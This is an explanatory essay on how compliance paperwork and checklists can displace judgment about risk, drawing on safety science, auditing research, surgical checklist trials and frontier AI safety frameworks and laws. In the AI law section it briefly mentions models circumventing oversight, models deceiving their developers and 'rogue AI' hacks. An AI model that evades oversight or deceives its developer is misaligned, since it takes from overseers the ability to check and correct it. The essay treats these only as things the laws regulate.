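# Defensive compliance and checklist culture: when following rules displaces judgment about risk

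## What it means for compliance to crowd out risk judgment

When an organisation must prove that it follows safety or conduct rules, its staff can come to give the proof the attention that the hazard needs. This problem is called defensive compliance or checklist culture. Suppose a bank's compliance officer reviews a transfer that monitoring software has flagged. She checks the customer's history, finds an ordinary house purchase and does not believe anyone has committed a crime. She still files a suspicious activity report, which a bank must send to the authorities when it suspects that a transaction involves crime, because a regulator could punish the bank for a missing report and is much less likely to punish it for a needless one.

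People disagree about what such a case shows. Some see the officer's report as a small example of paperwork displacing judgment. Others answer that written rules exist because individual judgment is often bad, and that an officer free to follow her instincts would also let some launderers through. More suspicious observers think many firms keep compliance programmes mainly as legal protection. These groups often misunderstand one another, partly because "compliance" can mean obeying a rule or keeping the records that prove it was obeyed.

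### The terms

Compliance here means following a stated rule and producing the records that show it. A mechanic can do one without the other, by tightening a bolt and forgetting to sign for it, or by signing for a bolt that is still loose. Risk judgment means deciding how dangerous a particular situation is, including dangers that no rule names. The two are compatible. A rule that makes a pilot check the fuel also makes her think about fuel, and a good deal of compliance work is risk judgment written down. Compliance crowds out risk judgment only when the demand to comply, or to document compliance, causes risk judgment to decline. Extensive paperwork and an accident in the same organisation are not enough to establish that cause.

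Defensive compliance is doing or documenting more than a rule asks in order to avoid later blame rather than to reduce risk, as the bank officer does. Cosmetic compliance is keeping a programme to impress courts, regulators or the public when it has little effect on conduct. An example is a code of ethics that every employee signs each January and no manager consults. The two are easy to confuse from outside because they produce the same kind of paperwork, but they may call for opposite remedies. Heavier penalties for missing reports would push the frightened officer to file even more. A firm with a cosmetic programme might begin to take it seriously if inspectors looked beyond its documents and fined it for misconduct.

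### Four ways it can happen

Dilution makes useful warnings harder to find because people file many low-value ones with them. An investigator who receives nine hundred reports a month, most of them like the bank officer's, may reach the one about a trafficking ring too late. Diversion shifts time and attention from looking for hazards to producing records. For example, a site supervisor might spend the morning completing permits instead of walking the site.

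False assurance occurs when people take a completed document as evidence that the hazard is under control. For example, a manager sees a signed risk assessment for a storage tank and sends welders in without asking whether anyone tested the air. Distorted assessment occurs when people alter a risk finding to avoid triggering a burdensome rule. For example, a bridge inspector who knows that the grade "serious" will close the road writes "moderate" instead.

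These problems leave different evidence. Dilution should lower the share of useful reports as their number grows. Diversion should be visible in how people spend their hours. False assurance should show up when decision-makers justify their decisions by citing a document but cannot say what is in it. Distorted assessment is harder to detect because the record looks like honest judgment, though a cluster of findings just below the grade that would trigger burdensome requirements would be a clue. Cutting forms would not fix distorted assessment, since it requires no extra paperwork.

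### Telling crowding out from rule-breaking

Investigators often find badly completed forms after an accident, but not every one is a symptom of checklist culture. If stricter adherence to the same rules would have reduced the hazard, the failure was ordinary rule-breaking and is not evidence of crowding out. This test removes most of the false positives. In the welders' case, if the procedure called for an air test and the foreman ticked the box without doing one, stricter adherence would have protected them. If he instead tested for oxygen and flammable gas exactly as the procedure specified, and a toxic vapour from the tank's previous contents killed the welders, stricter adherence would not have saved them.

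A "no" is not enough to show crowding out. The rule may have been a poor one, or the danger may have been one that nobody would have foreseen, with or without a form. Showing crowding out also requires some sign that the procedure occupied or reassured people who would otherwise have noticed the danger. For example, a foreman who used to ask what a tank had held might have stopped asking once the form was introduced.

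The test excludes mixed cases, even when diversion may have caused the breach. For example, a foreman sometimes has so much paperwork that he ticks off checks without doing them. Excluding such cases seems acceptable, because otherwise every broken rule could count as proof that there were too many rules. Very broad rules are a bigger problem. If a rule requires staff to identify all foreseeable hazards, almost any lapse of judgment is also a breach, so the test can no longer distinguish the two.

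### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

Some AI developers now publish frontier AI safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve as they stood then, and some companies have since revised theirs.

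The typical framework starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to catastrophe, such as a novice using it to make a biological weapon. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, for example, is the point at which a model can give meaningful help to people with only basic technical training who want to create known threats. Staff then run evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold or is close to it, and they try to draw out its full ability so that they don't underestimate it. Some of the safeguards required at a threshold protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run, and others restrict what users can get the model to do. Governance provisions specify who decides, who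 checks the decision, and how the company may change the policy.

The twelve policies METR compared differed in what they covered. All had safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine had capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven addressed eliciting a model's full capabilities.

Nearly every step requires judgment, especially deciding whether messy results cross a threshold. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other developers. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds, arguing that they are more flexible while the science is young. A numerical cut-off makes compliance easy to prove, but a passing score can reassure people about dangers the benchmark never measured. Wording such as "meaningful help" requires judgment, but it also makes it easier for an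 assessor under commercial pressure to reach the convenient answer.

### What the law requires developers to publish, follow and report

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and legislators have since built on them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American bills with the European rules and with voluntary commitments, and finds the same core in all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers under the Californian and New York laws, and of companies that have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

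| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act |
| Publish | Framework, plus a transparency report with each new frontier model | The same, with a framework that goes into detail | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or mitigate risk |
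| Follow | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework and the Code's commitments |
| Send to authorities | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models, every three months by default | The same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | The full framework and a full report on each model |
| Report incidents within | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

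Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security of model weights, and the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For each new frontier model, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

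Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards or methods for a framework but obliges a company to follow whatever it has written, which is an unusual way to set a binding standard. A developer can change the text if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. This leaves room for judgment, since the people who know the models choose the methods. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises few and vague, because the attorney general can enforce precise ones. Legislators dropped a requirement for third-party audits before passage.

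SB 53 also sets a high bar for reportable incidents. Except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer, an incident must have caused death or injury, or involved harm from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it (more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the first "rogue AI" hacks. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Two months later, his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

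After amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the Californian text, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws differ mostly in supervision. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an office within the Department of Financial Services will collect the filings and may write further reporting rules. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first.

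The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, those duties applied from 2 August 2025, the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Signing the Code of Practice is optional. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only.

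The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in trying to write judgment into the rules. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to explain in each model report why the remaining risks are acceptable, and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. At least once a year, signatories must also review whether they have adhered to their framework and whether it is adequate to the risks. Samwald and colleagues tell readers to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, and offer staff surveys on whether people feel able to raise concerns as one indicator of a healthy risk culture. Even so, they state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

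Compliance would crowd out risk judgment if a developer under any of these regimes ran every evaluation its framework promises, filed each summary on time, and for that reason paid less attention to a danger the framework does not list. A developer that skipped a promised evaluation would simply be breaking the rules. People who draft these frameworks know that a document can follow the rules closely and still leave the hazard in place. METR (2025) released a template framework in November 2025, drawn mainly from the EU Code and partly from SB 53, and wrote in the introduction that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

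## The case that paperwork displaces attention to hazards

### Making work auditable

METR's doubts about its own template are consistent with the argument of *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor who visits a hospital for a few days can check whether it has a system for controlling the quality of its surgery and whether that system has left records, but he cannot judge the surgery itself. Managers learn to build systems that leave good records, and over time they reshape the work to make it auditable.

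Audits could crowd out judgment only if they change the work itself. Sometimes they don't, as when a hospital sets up an office to produce whatever the auditors want while its surgeons work as before. This wastes money but doesn't affect the surgeons' judgment. In other cases, the auditors' demands change what staff regard as good work, so that a teacher plans the lessons she can document rather than the ones her class needs.

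After the 2008 financial crisis, Power turned to enterprise risk management, in which a firm lists the risks across all its departments, decides how much risk it will accept (its "risk appetite") and sets controls to stay within that limit. According to Eight to Late (2012), a management blog, most practitioners accept that this lets a firm deal with its risks as a whole. Power (2009), in *The risk management of nothing*, argued that a "logic of the audit trail" had shaped these programmes. Firms favoured controls that left evidence for auditors, so they managed risks inside their own boundaries and neglected their dependence on one another. A bank could document its checks on every loan without considering what would happen if all its lenders withdrew at once. Power wrote that, at worst, such programmes gave an illusory sense of security.

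This was an interpretation of the crisis, and Power did not test it by comparing banks with longer and shorter audit trails. His later work is more cautious. In his 2016 essay *Artefacts of risk management*, he described people who sometimes resist the pull of auditability and sometimes give in to it, and he left open when accountability crowds out performance.

### Why records win

Power says less about why competent people who care about hazards would put the records first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume laziness or dishonesty. They tried to explain, among other things, why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and their workers would respond to bonuses. They argued that most jobs combine several tasks, and a bonus for one can draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers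 who are paid for their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and whatever else the test doesn't measure.

Suppose a site supervisor divides her day between keeping records and looking for hazards, and her employer can measure only the record-keeping. Both tasks tire her equally, so how hard she finds the day depends only on the total hours she works. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus because they would rather be moderately busy than idle. Up to that amount, the supervisor does not mind how she divides her time, and she divides it as her employer asks.

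Now the employer pays her a bonus of b for each hour of records. She chooses her hours to make b × t1 − C(t1 + t2) as large as possible, so she adds hours of records until the cost of one more hour, C′(t1 + t2), has risen to b. Moving an hour from looking for hazards to keeping records earns her another b and makes her no more tired, because her total hours stay the same. She therefore moves hours until t2 is zero. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, and so does a fine for each missing record.

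Suppose she will work eight hours without a bonus, and her employer asks her to spend three on records and five walking the site. She would need at least $6 to work a ninth hour, $9 for a tenth and $14 for an eleventh. If her employer pays a $10 bonus for each hour spent on records, she works ten hours and spends them all on records.

Few supervisors would stop looking for hazards altogether. Suppose this one also cares about finding them, and values her first hour on site at $30 and the next four at $20, $12, $8 and $4. She keeps the three hours she values more than the bonus and gives up the other two.

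| | Hours on records | Hours looking for hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| $10 bonus, and she has no preference between the tasks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| $10 bonus, and she cares about finding hazards | 7 | 3 | 10 |

In both cases with a bonus, her employer sees longer hours and fuller records.

The result depends on the assumption that the two tasks compete for the same effort, so that an hour on records makes an hour on site more burdensome. If the burdens were separate, C1(t1) + C2(t2), the bonus would produce more records without changing her time on site, t2. If she had to inspect the site to complete each record, the bonus would increase her time there. Whether paperwork displaces attention therefore depends largely on whether people can fill in the form without looking at the hazard.

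Many Australian firms ask workers to complete a "take five", a short hazard checklist, before they start a task. Jop Havinga and Drew Rae studied how workers at a large utility company used it. Ben Hutchinson, a safety professional who wrote his doctoral research on false assurance, described their findings to Kell in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, a 2025 podcast. He said workers often filled in the cards in advance, sometimes a week's worth at a time. The cards did little to change their decisions, and workers used them to justify what they were going to do anyway.

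Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus when an employer needs two tasks done but can measure only one. By the same reasoning, a regulator that punishes missing records less severely might increase attention to hazards, but it would also lose some records it needs.

### Safety work and the safety of work

If people can produce records without reducing danger, some of what firms do in the name of safety may have little to do with preventing injuries. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" for everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as inductions, audits and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. In their account, it may prevent injuries, but firms also do it for other reasons, such as reassuring a client,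 and understanding it requires understanding those reasons.

Rae and Provan distinguish safety work from safety itself and divide safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that the firm values safety, demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace, for instance by adding a guard rail. *Smoke screen safety*, a hostile blog review, objects that safety means helping people tackle risk, not any of these four things. Rae and Provan's distinction between safety work and safety weakens this objection.

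*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations. They often could not state an objective for a task. Line managers' objectives took priority over their advice, so they may have spent time on paperwork because managers would not let them change the workplace. If so, cutting the paperwork would not lead them to spend more time on hazards.

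In 2018 Rae and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for the build-up of procedures, paperwork and jobs that exist for the sake of safety but do not make frontline work safer. RMIT, an Australian university, uses the same definition in a position paper. Rae and colleagues identify clutter by asking whether an activity contributes to safety, how confident people are that it does, and whether they agree. *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the study, describes common forms of clutter. A firm duplicates work when it asks for the same risk assessment on two forms, generalises when it applies a precaution meant for one dangerous task to every task, and overspecifies when it dictates details that make no difference to the danger.

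Safety clutter accumulates because activities are easier to add than to remove. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity, and that even deliberate attempts to simplify tended to produce broader rules instead of fewer. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes the same pattern in construction. After a serious incident, companies imposed requirements well beyond the work that had gone wrong, and crews then had to meet them on jobs where the risk was absent. Some practices rested on mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that a firm's total rate of recordable injuries reliably indicates its risk of serious ones. Others had outlived their purpose. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that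 "does not match what we actually do now".

Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, reported in the safety magazine HindSight (2017) that his organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19%, or about 400, had been opened fewer than five times, even counting the people who wrote them. Horsley thought that staff often wrote such documents so that the organisation could say after an incident that it had a policy. This is defensive compliance, but it is weak evidence that paperwork diverts attention from hazards, because a document that staff rarely open takes up little of their attention once it is written.

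Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist who worked on several of these studies, calls the wider trend the bureaucratisation of safety. In a 2014 article, he granted that central rules, standard procedures and record-keeping had helped to reduce harm. But he argued that each new measure now achieved less, and that safety had become something staff accounted for to managers and regulators, when it should have been a responsibility towards the people doing dangerous work. Sociologists since Max Weber have argued that bureaucracies produce side effects that work against their own goals, and Dekker and Pitzer (2015) trace the problem to this tendency. They hold safety organisations and the safety profession partly responsible for stalled progress in reducing accidents. The stall is poor evidence for this, because the accidents that remain after decades of improvement may be harder to prevent.

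### Plans and audits that reassure

The multitask model explains how paperwork diverts attention from hazards, but not why managers who have time to look for hazards feel no need to. Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, offered an explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills and for evacuating people around nuclear plants, and called the least realistic of them "fantasy documents". Hardly anyone had enough experience of such disasters to know whether the plans would work. The plans were still useful because they persuaded people that experts had the danger under control. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico is a well-known later candidate for the label.

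Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, applied the idea to everyday paperwork. They call a document an "enabling device" when it allows work to begin. A builder, for example, may have to send the client an emergency plan before opening a site. Writing the plan might lead the builder to rehearse an evacuation, but the client will let work start whether or not the rehearsal happens.

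Hutchinson and colleagues argue that such a document can go wrong in four ways. It can become more speculative than functional, make assumptions seem more real by giving them a visible form, or satisfy people's need to solve a problem without solving it. Managers can also start to manage the document instead of the problem. The argument is theoretical and doesn't draw on a sample, so it explains how false assurance could arise but not how often it does.

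Hutchinson gave Kell the example of the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine's ventilation plan appeared to follow the best Australian practice but could not control the gas, and Hutchinson thinks that having a plan made managers less worried about gas than they should have been. If so, the plan gave them false assurance. But the Royal Commission found that directors and managers had given too little attention to safety in their drive to produce coal. Under that pressure, managers might have overlooked the gas even without a plan.

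A good audit ought to catch a plan like Pike River's. *Audit masquerade*, a study by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (discussed on the research podcast The Safety of Work), tested what audits catch by examining 327 corrective actions that auditors had asked for inside one large organisation. The auditors' recommendations were often superficial. Hutchinson told Kell that the auditors almost never dealt directly with a source of harm, even in audits meant to cover the most serious risks. They examined the vehicle management plan when the danger was that a vehicle might crush someone, and the permit for working at height when the danger was a fall.

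Checking documents is a legitimate purpose for an audit, and some auditors told Hutchinson it was the only one. The harm comes when executives believe the audit has also tested whether the controls work. Hutchinson suggests asking a board what it thinks its audits do, then finding out whether the board is right.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, approached the question from the other end, through 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done and did not do. From these they drew nine kinds of failure in four groups:

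- Auditors misread how serious a threat was.
- They responded inadequately as known problems grew worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit, which got in the way of managing the problems.
- Auditors gave too little attention to critical hazards, either because they concentrated on paperwork or because they missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues use the term "failing silently" for an audit that misses a threat while praising the site. This kind of failure best fits the idea of false assurance, because it can leave managers more confident than they would have been with no audit.

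Auditors made similar criticisms when Hutchinson interviewed them for a later study. They described "safety theatre", in which companies choose what an auditor will see and some sites stop work on the day of the visit. An auditor with two days on an unfamiliar site may suspect that something is wrong but still accept a document that meets the requirement.

### How far the evidence goes

Accident reports are a biased sample because nobody writes one when an audit prevents an explosion, so 44 reports on disasters cannot show how often audits fail. Hindsight adds another bias. Once an investigator knows which valve leaked, an audit that covered two hundred other things looks unfocused, though the auditor had no reason at the time to single out that valve. The same caution applies to famous cases such as the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. In *The everyday life of risk management*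 (2014), Power observed that disasters attract this kind of study because they are spectacular and generate inquiries, and he turned to how people handle risk on ordinary days.

Hutchinson searched thousands of accident reports, including every investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board, and told Kell that he recalled only about 58 that contained the word "audit". He acknowledges that he cannot tell whether audits rarely mattered or investigators rarely thought to mention them.

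Hutchinson and colleagues partly answer the problem of hindsight. They use the investigators' statements as evidence of what people expect from an audit and where audits fall short, which does not require a representative sample. The 327 corrective actions also came from routine audits, not ones chosen because of an accident. However, all the actions came from a single organisation, and Hutchinson began the research after an infuriating encounter with an external auditor. Asked on The Safety of Work whether audits improve safety, he said, "Possibly, but it depends." He has since softened his view and thinks that audits probably do more good than harm, though not always in the way people suppose.

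Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, suggests that auditing may not have had its intended effect in New Zealand, where people are twice as likely to die at work as in Australia and seven times as likely as in the United Kingdom. Those countries also differ in their industries and in much else, so the comparison does not settle whether auditing works.

The most serious gap is that few studies measure attention directly. The ethnography of safety professionals comes close, but it has no comparison group with less paperwork. A better test would withdraw a form from randomly chosen sites and compare how many planted hazards workers noticed with and without it. Rae et al. (2020) concede in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that their field lacks good research on interventions. Critics of paperwork can fairly reply that the firms adding forms have no better evidence that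 forms work. Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety* (2020) likewise asked regulators what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems to influence frontline work. But a form that has never been shown to help may be merely useless, and the claim that it displaces judgment is a stronger one. The take-five study is some of the best support for part of that claim, since it suggests that workers can complete a safety record without thinking about the job.

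Other records are harder to fake. Kell, who runs a start-up that sells safety software, said that his company spent three months preparing for an information security audit and became much more secure, because it had to fix a long list of real weaknesses before it could pass. In the multitask model's terms, rewarding the company for the certificate also rewarded it for improving its security. Rules can also support the judgment of people with little power. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) points out that a rule can give workers grounds to stop a job. A labourer who thinks a trench looks unsafe may find it easier to refuse to enter if he can point to a rule that requires supports.

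## The case for written rules and checklists

### Deciding before the pressure comes

The labourer at the trench can point to a rule because someone studied trenches that had collapsed, worked out what would have held them up and wrote it down. He benefits from what was learned from those accidents without having seen one. He can also follow the rule in his first week or at the end of a double shift, when his own judgment is least reliable.

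In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams mostly criticise detailed rules imposed from outside, but they identify several circumstances that favour them. Rules help in an emergency, when people have little time to work out what to do. They also help when many people act together and each needs to know what the others will do, which is why drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use. A concrete rule is also easy to check, since an inspector can see that a machine lacks its guard without waiting for an accident.

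Defenders of written rules also distrust judgment under commercial pressure. Suppose a refinery's procedure requires a shutdown when a vessel passes a certain temperature, and the reading exceeds that limit on a day when a shipment is late. The manager may sincerely conclude that the sensor is faulty. The engineer who set the limit years earlier did so without that pressure. On this view, discretion is itself the threat, because people can mistake their own self-serving reasoning for expertise. AI developers' commitments to stop at a capability threshold rest on similar reasoning.

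Some of the best support for this argument comes from Dekker, a critic of safety bureaucracy. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes how working practice drifts from written procedure. A crew departs slightly from the rule, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes normal, so the next small departure starts from there. The crew does not feel that it is breaking any rule. Managers can measure punctuality and cost, but they cannot easily measure how much safety they have given up. A written procedure at least gives an outsider a fixed point from which to measure the drift.

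Some accidents seem to support the case for written rules. In 1999, workers at a nuclear plant in Tokaimura, Japan, caused a radiation accident by pouring uranium into a tank from a bucket instead of moving it through pipes as the official procedure required. A study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that crews may deviate just as often on flights that end safely, so a list of accidents cannot show that deviation caused them. Defenders of rules need studies that compare outcomes with and without the rule, and the best known of these come from hospitals.

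### Catheters and operating theatres

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a fatal infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, as they adopted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing unneeded catheters. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

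The units received much more than a checklist, though people sometimes credit it alone for this result. Researchers coached a doctor and a nurse to lead each team. Hospitals stocked a cart with the necessary supplies, staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step except in emergencies, and teams saw their own infection figures every month. Pronovost and colleagues did not test these parts separately, and they could not randomise the units. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the programme, although the 53 with continuous data improved at least as much.

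Later evidence suggests the effect was real but hard to repeat. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, cite a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals given the programme improved faster than the general trend. England then ran its own version in more than 200 units. The infection rate fell to 1.48, about the same as Michigan's, but units still waiting to join improved as quickly as those taking part. Of the 17 participating units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited, one transformed its practice, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little.

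The English result is weaker evidence against rules than it looks. The health department had made almost the same practices official policy in 2007, two years before the programme began, so the units waiting to join already had the rules. The comparison therefore tested what the programme added to existing rules.

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item checklist for surgery that the team confirms aloud, including the patient's identity, the planned procedure and protection against infection. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced it, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often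 they used a surgical checklist.

In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues treated the checklists' introduction as a natural experiment. They compared a three-month period before the checklist with a three-month period after it at each of 101 hospitals, and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
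|---|---|---|
| Size before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

### Did Ontario test the checklist or the form?

One reading is that the checklist does little for survival and the earlier study overstated its effect. The eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching, which can improve performance by itself. Journals are also more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure, whereas the Ontario study covered almost every hospital in the province that performed surgery. In a 2019 debate with Haynes and Atul Gawande (*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*), Urbach and Justin Dimick also argued that modern hospitals already required most of the steps on the list, and that nobody had shown that any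 one of them reduced deaths.

The other possible explanation is that staff ticked the form without carrying out the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, and after June 2010 the provincial figure never fell below 98%. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, who wrote the study's accompanying editorial, thought such figures were unlikely to be true. When a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it in full for only 39% of operations. Haynes and Gawande say that an early mandate in England, which came without help in using the checklist, led to very high rates of documentation but patchy use.

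Nobody watched enough Ontario operations to decide between these interpretations. The province required no formal team training, which supports the view that teams merely ticked the form. But 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had introduced the checklist with an educational programme or some other special effort. The Dutch hospital's results are also inconclusive. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams completed the whole list, but teams may skip items when they are rushing a dying patient into surgery.

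Haynes and Gawande also argue that the study could have missed a real benefit because it covered a short period and included many minor operations that hardly anyone dies from. Urbach and colleagues had partly answered this by showing that longer periods gave similar results and that the fall in deaths among inpatients, from 1.71% to 1.58%, was not significant either. Even so, the overall odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That rules out anything close to a halving, but not a benefit that most patients would want. The fall from 0.71% to 0.65% means about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations.

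Neither reading shows that the checklist displaced judgment about risk. If staff ticked boxes for steps they had skipped, the failure was ordinary rule-breaking, and stricter adherence might have helped. Those ticks may also have created false assurance, since the ministry was publishing near-perfect figures. If staff followed the checklist and it made no difference, it took some of their time, but deaths did not rise. Recorded complications among outpatients rose, but those figures came from administrative records, which are a poor way to count complications, and neither side in the 2019 debate treated the rise as evidence of harm.

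*Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes a later randomised trial that Haugen and colleagues ran in two Norwegian hospitals. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every surgical unit eventually adopts the checklist, in random order. Units still waiting serve as the comparison, so that a general improvement in surgery is not mistaken for an effect of the checklist. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. Urbach and Dimick object that staff knew which units were using the checklist, and that the analysis left out patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied. This may have removed the operations that were going badly.

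Hospitals that introduced the checklist with more support have reported larger gains. In Scotland, which made it part of a national safety programme, deaths after surgery fell by a relative 36.6%, with no such trend among patients who had no operation, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but there was no effect across the state as a whole. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may have been the ones ready to improve anyway. Haynes and Gawande accept this, but reply that even motivated teams need a tool. Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using the checklist because it helps teams work together, and they disagree with Haynes and Gawande mainly about how many lives it saves.

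### When procedure and situation conflict

A surgical team can usually complete its checklist and still do whatever the patient needs. Other procedures require actions that may be wrong in the circumstances. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and identifies two models. In the top-down model, rules are fixed limits on workers' choices, imposed from above, and managers try to suppress violations. In the bottom-up model, rules are patterns that skilled workers develop through experience, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to the situation.

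When a procedure does not fit the situation, the top-down model predicts that departing from it adds to the danger, so the worker should ask her managers, who will write a new rule if one is needed. The bottom-up model predicts that an expert who adapts will often be safer than one who follows the text, and that adding rules will never cover all the exceptions.

Dekker illustrates the conflict with an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After the crew noticed smoke in the cockpit, the co-pilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early so that the plane would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire made the aircraft uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker does not establish that a faster descent would have saved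 them. He uses the crash to describe a double bind in which, after a disaster, people are blamed for inflexibility if they stuck to the procedure and for a violation if they adapted it. They often cannot know beforehand whether sticking to the procedure or adapting it will be the mistake.

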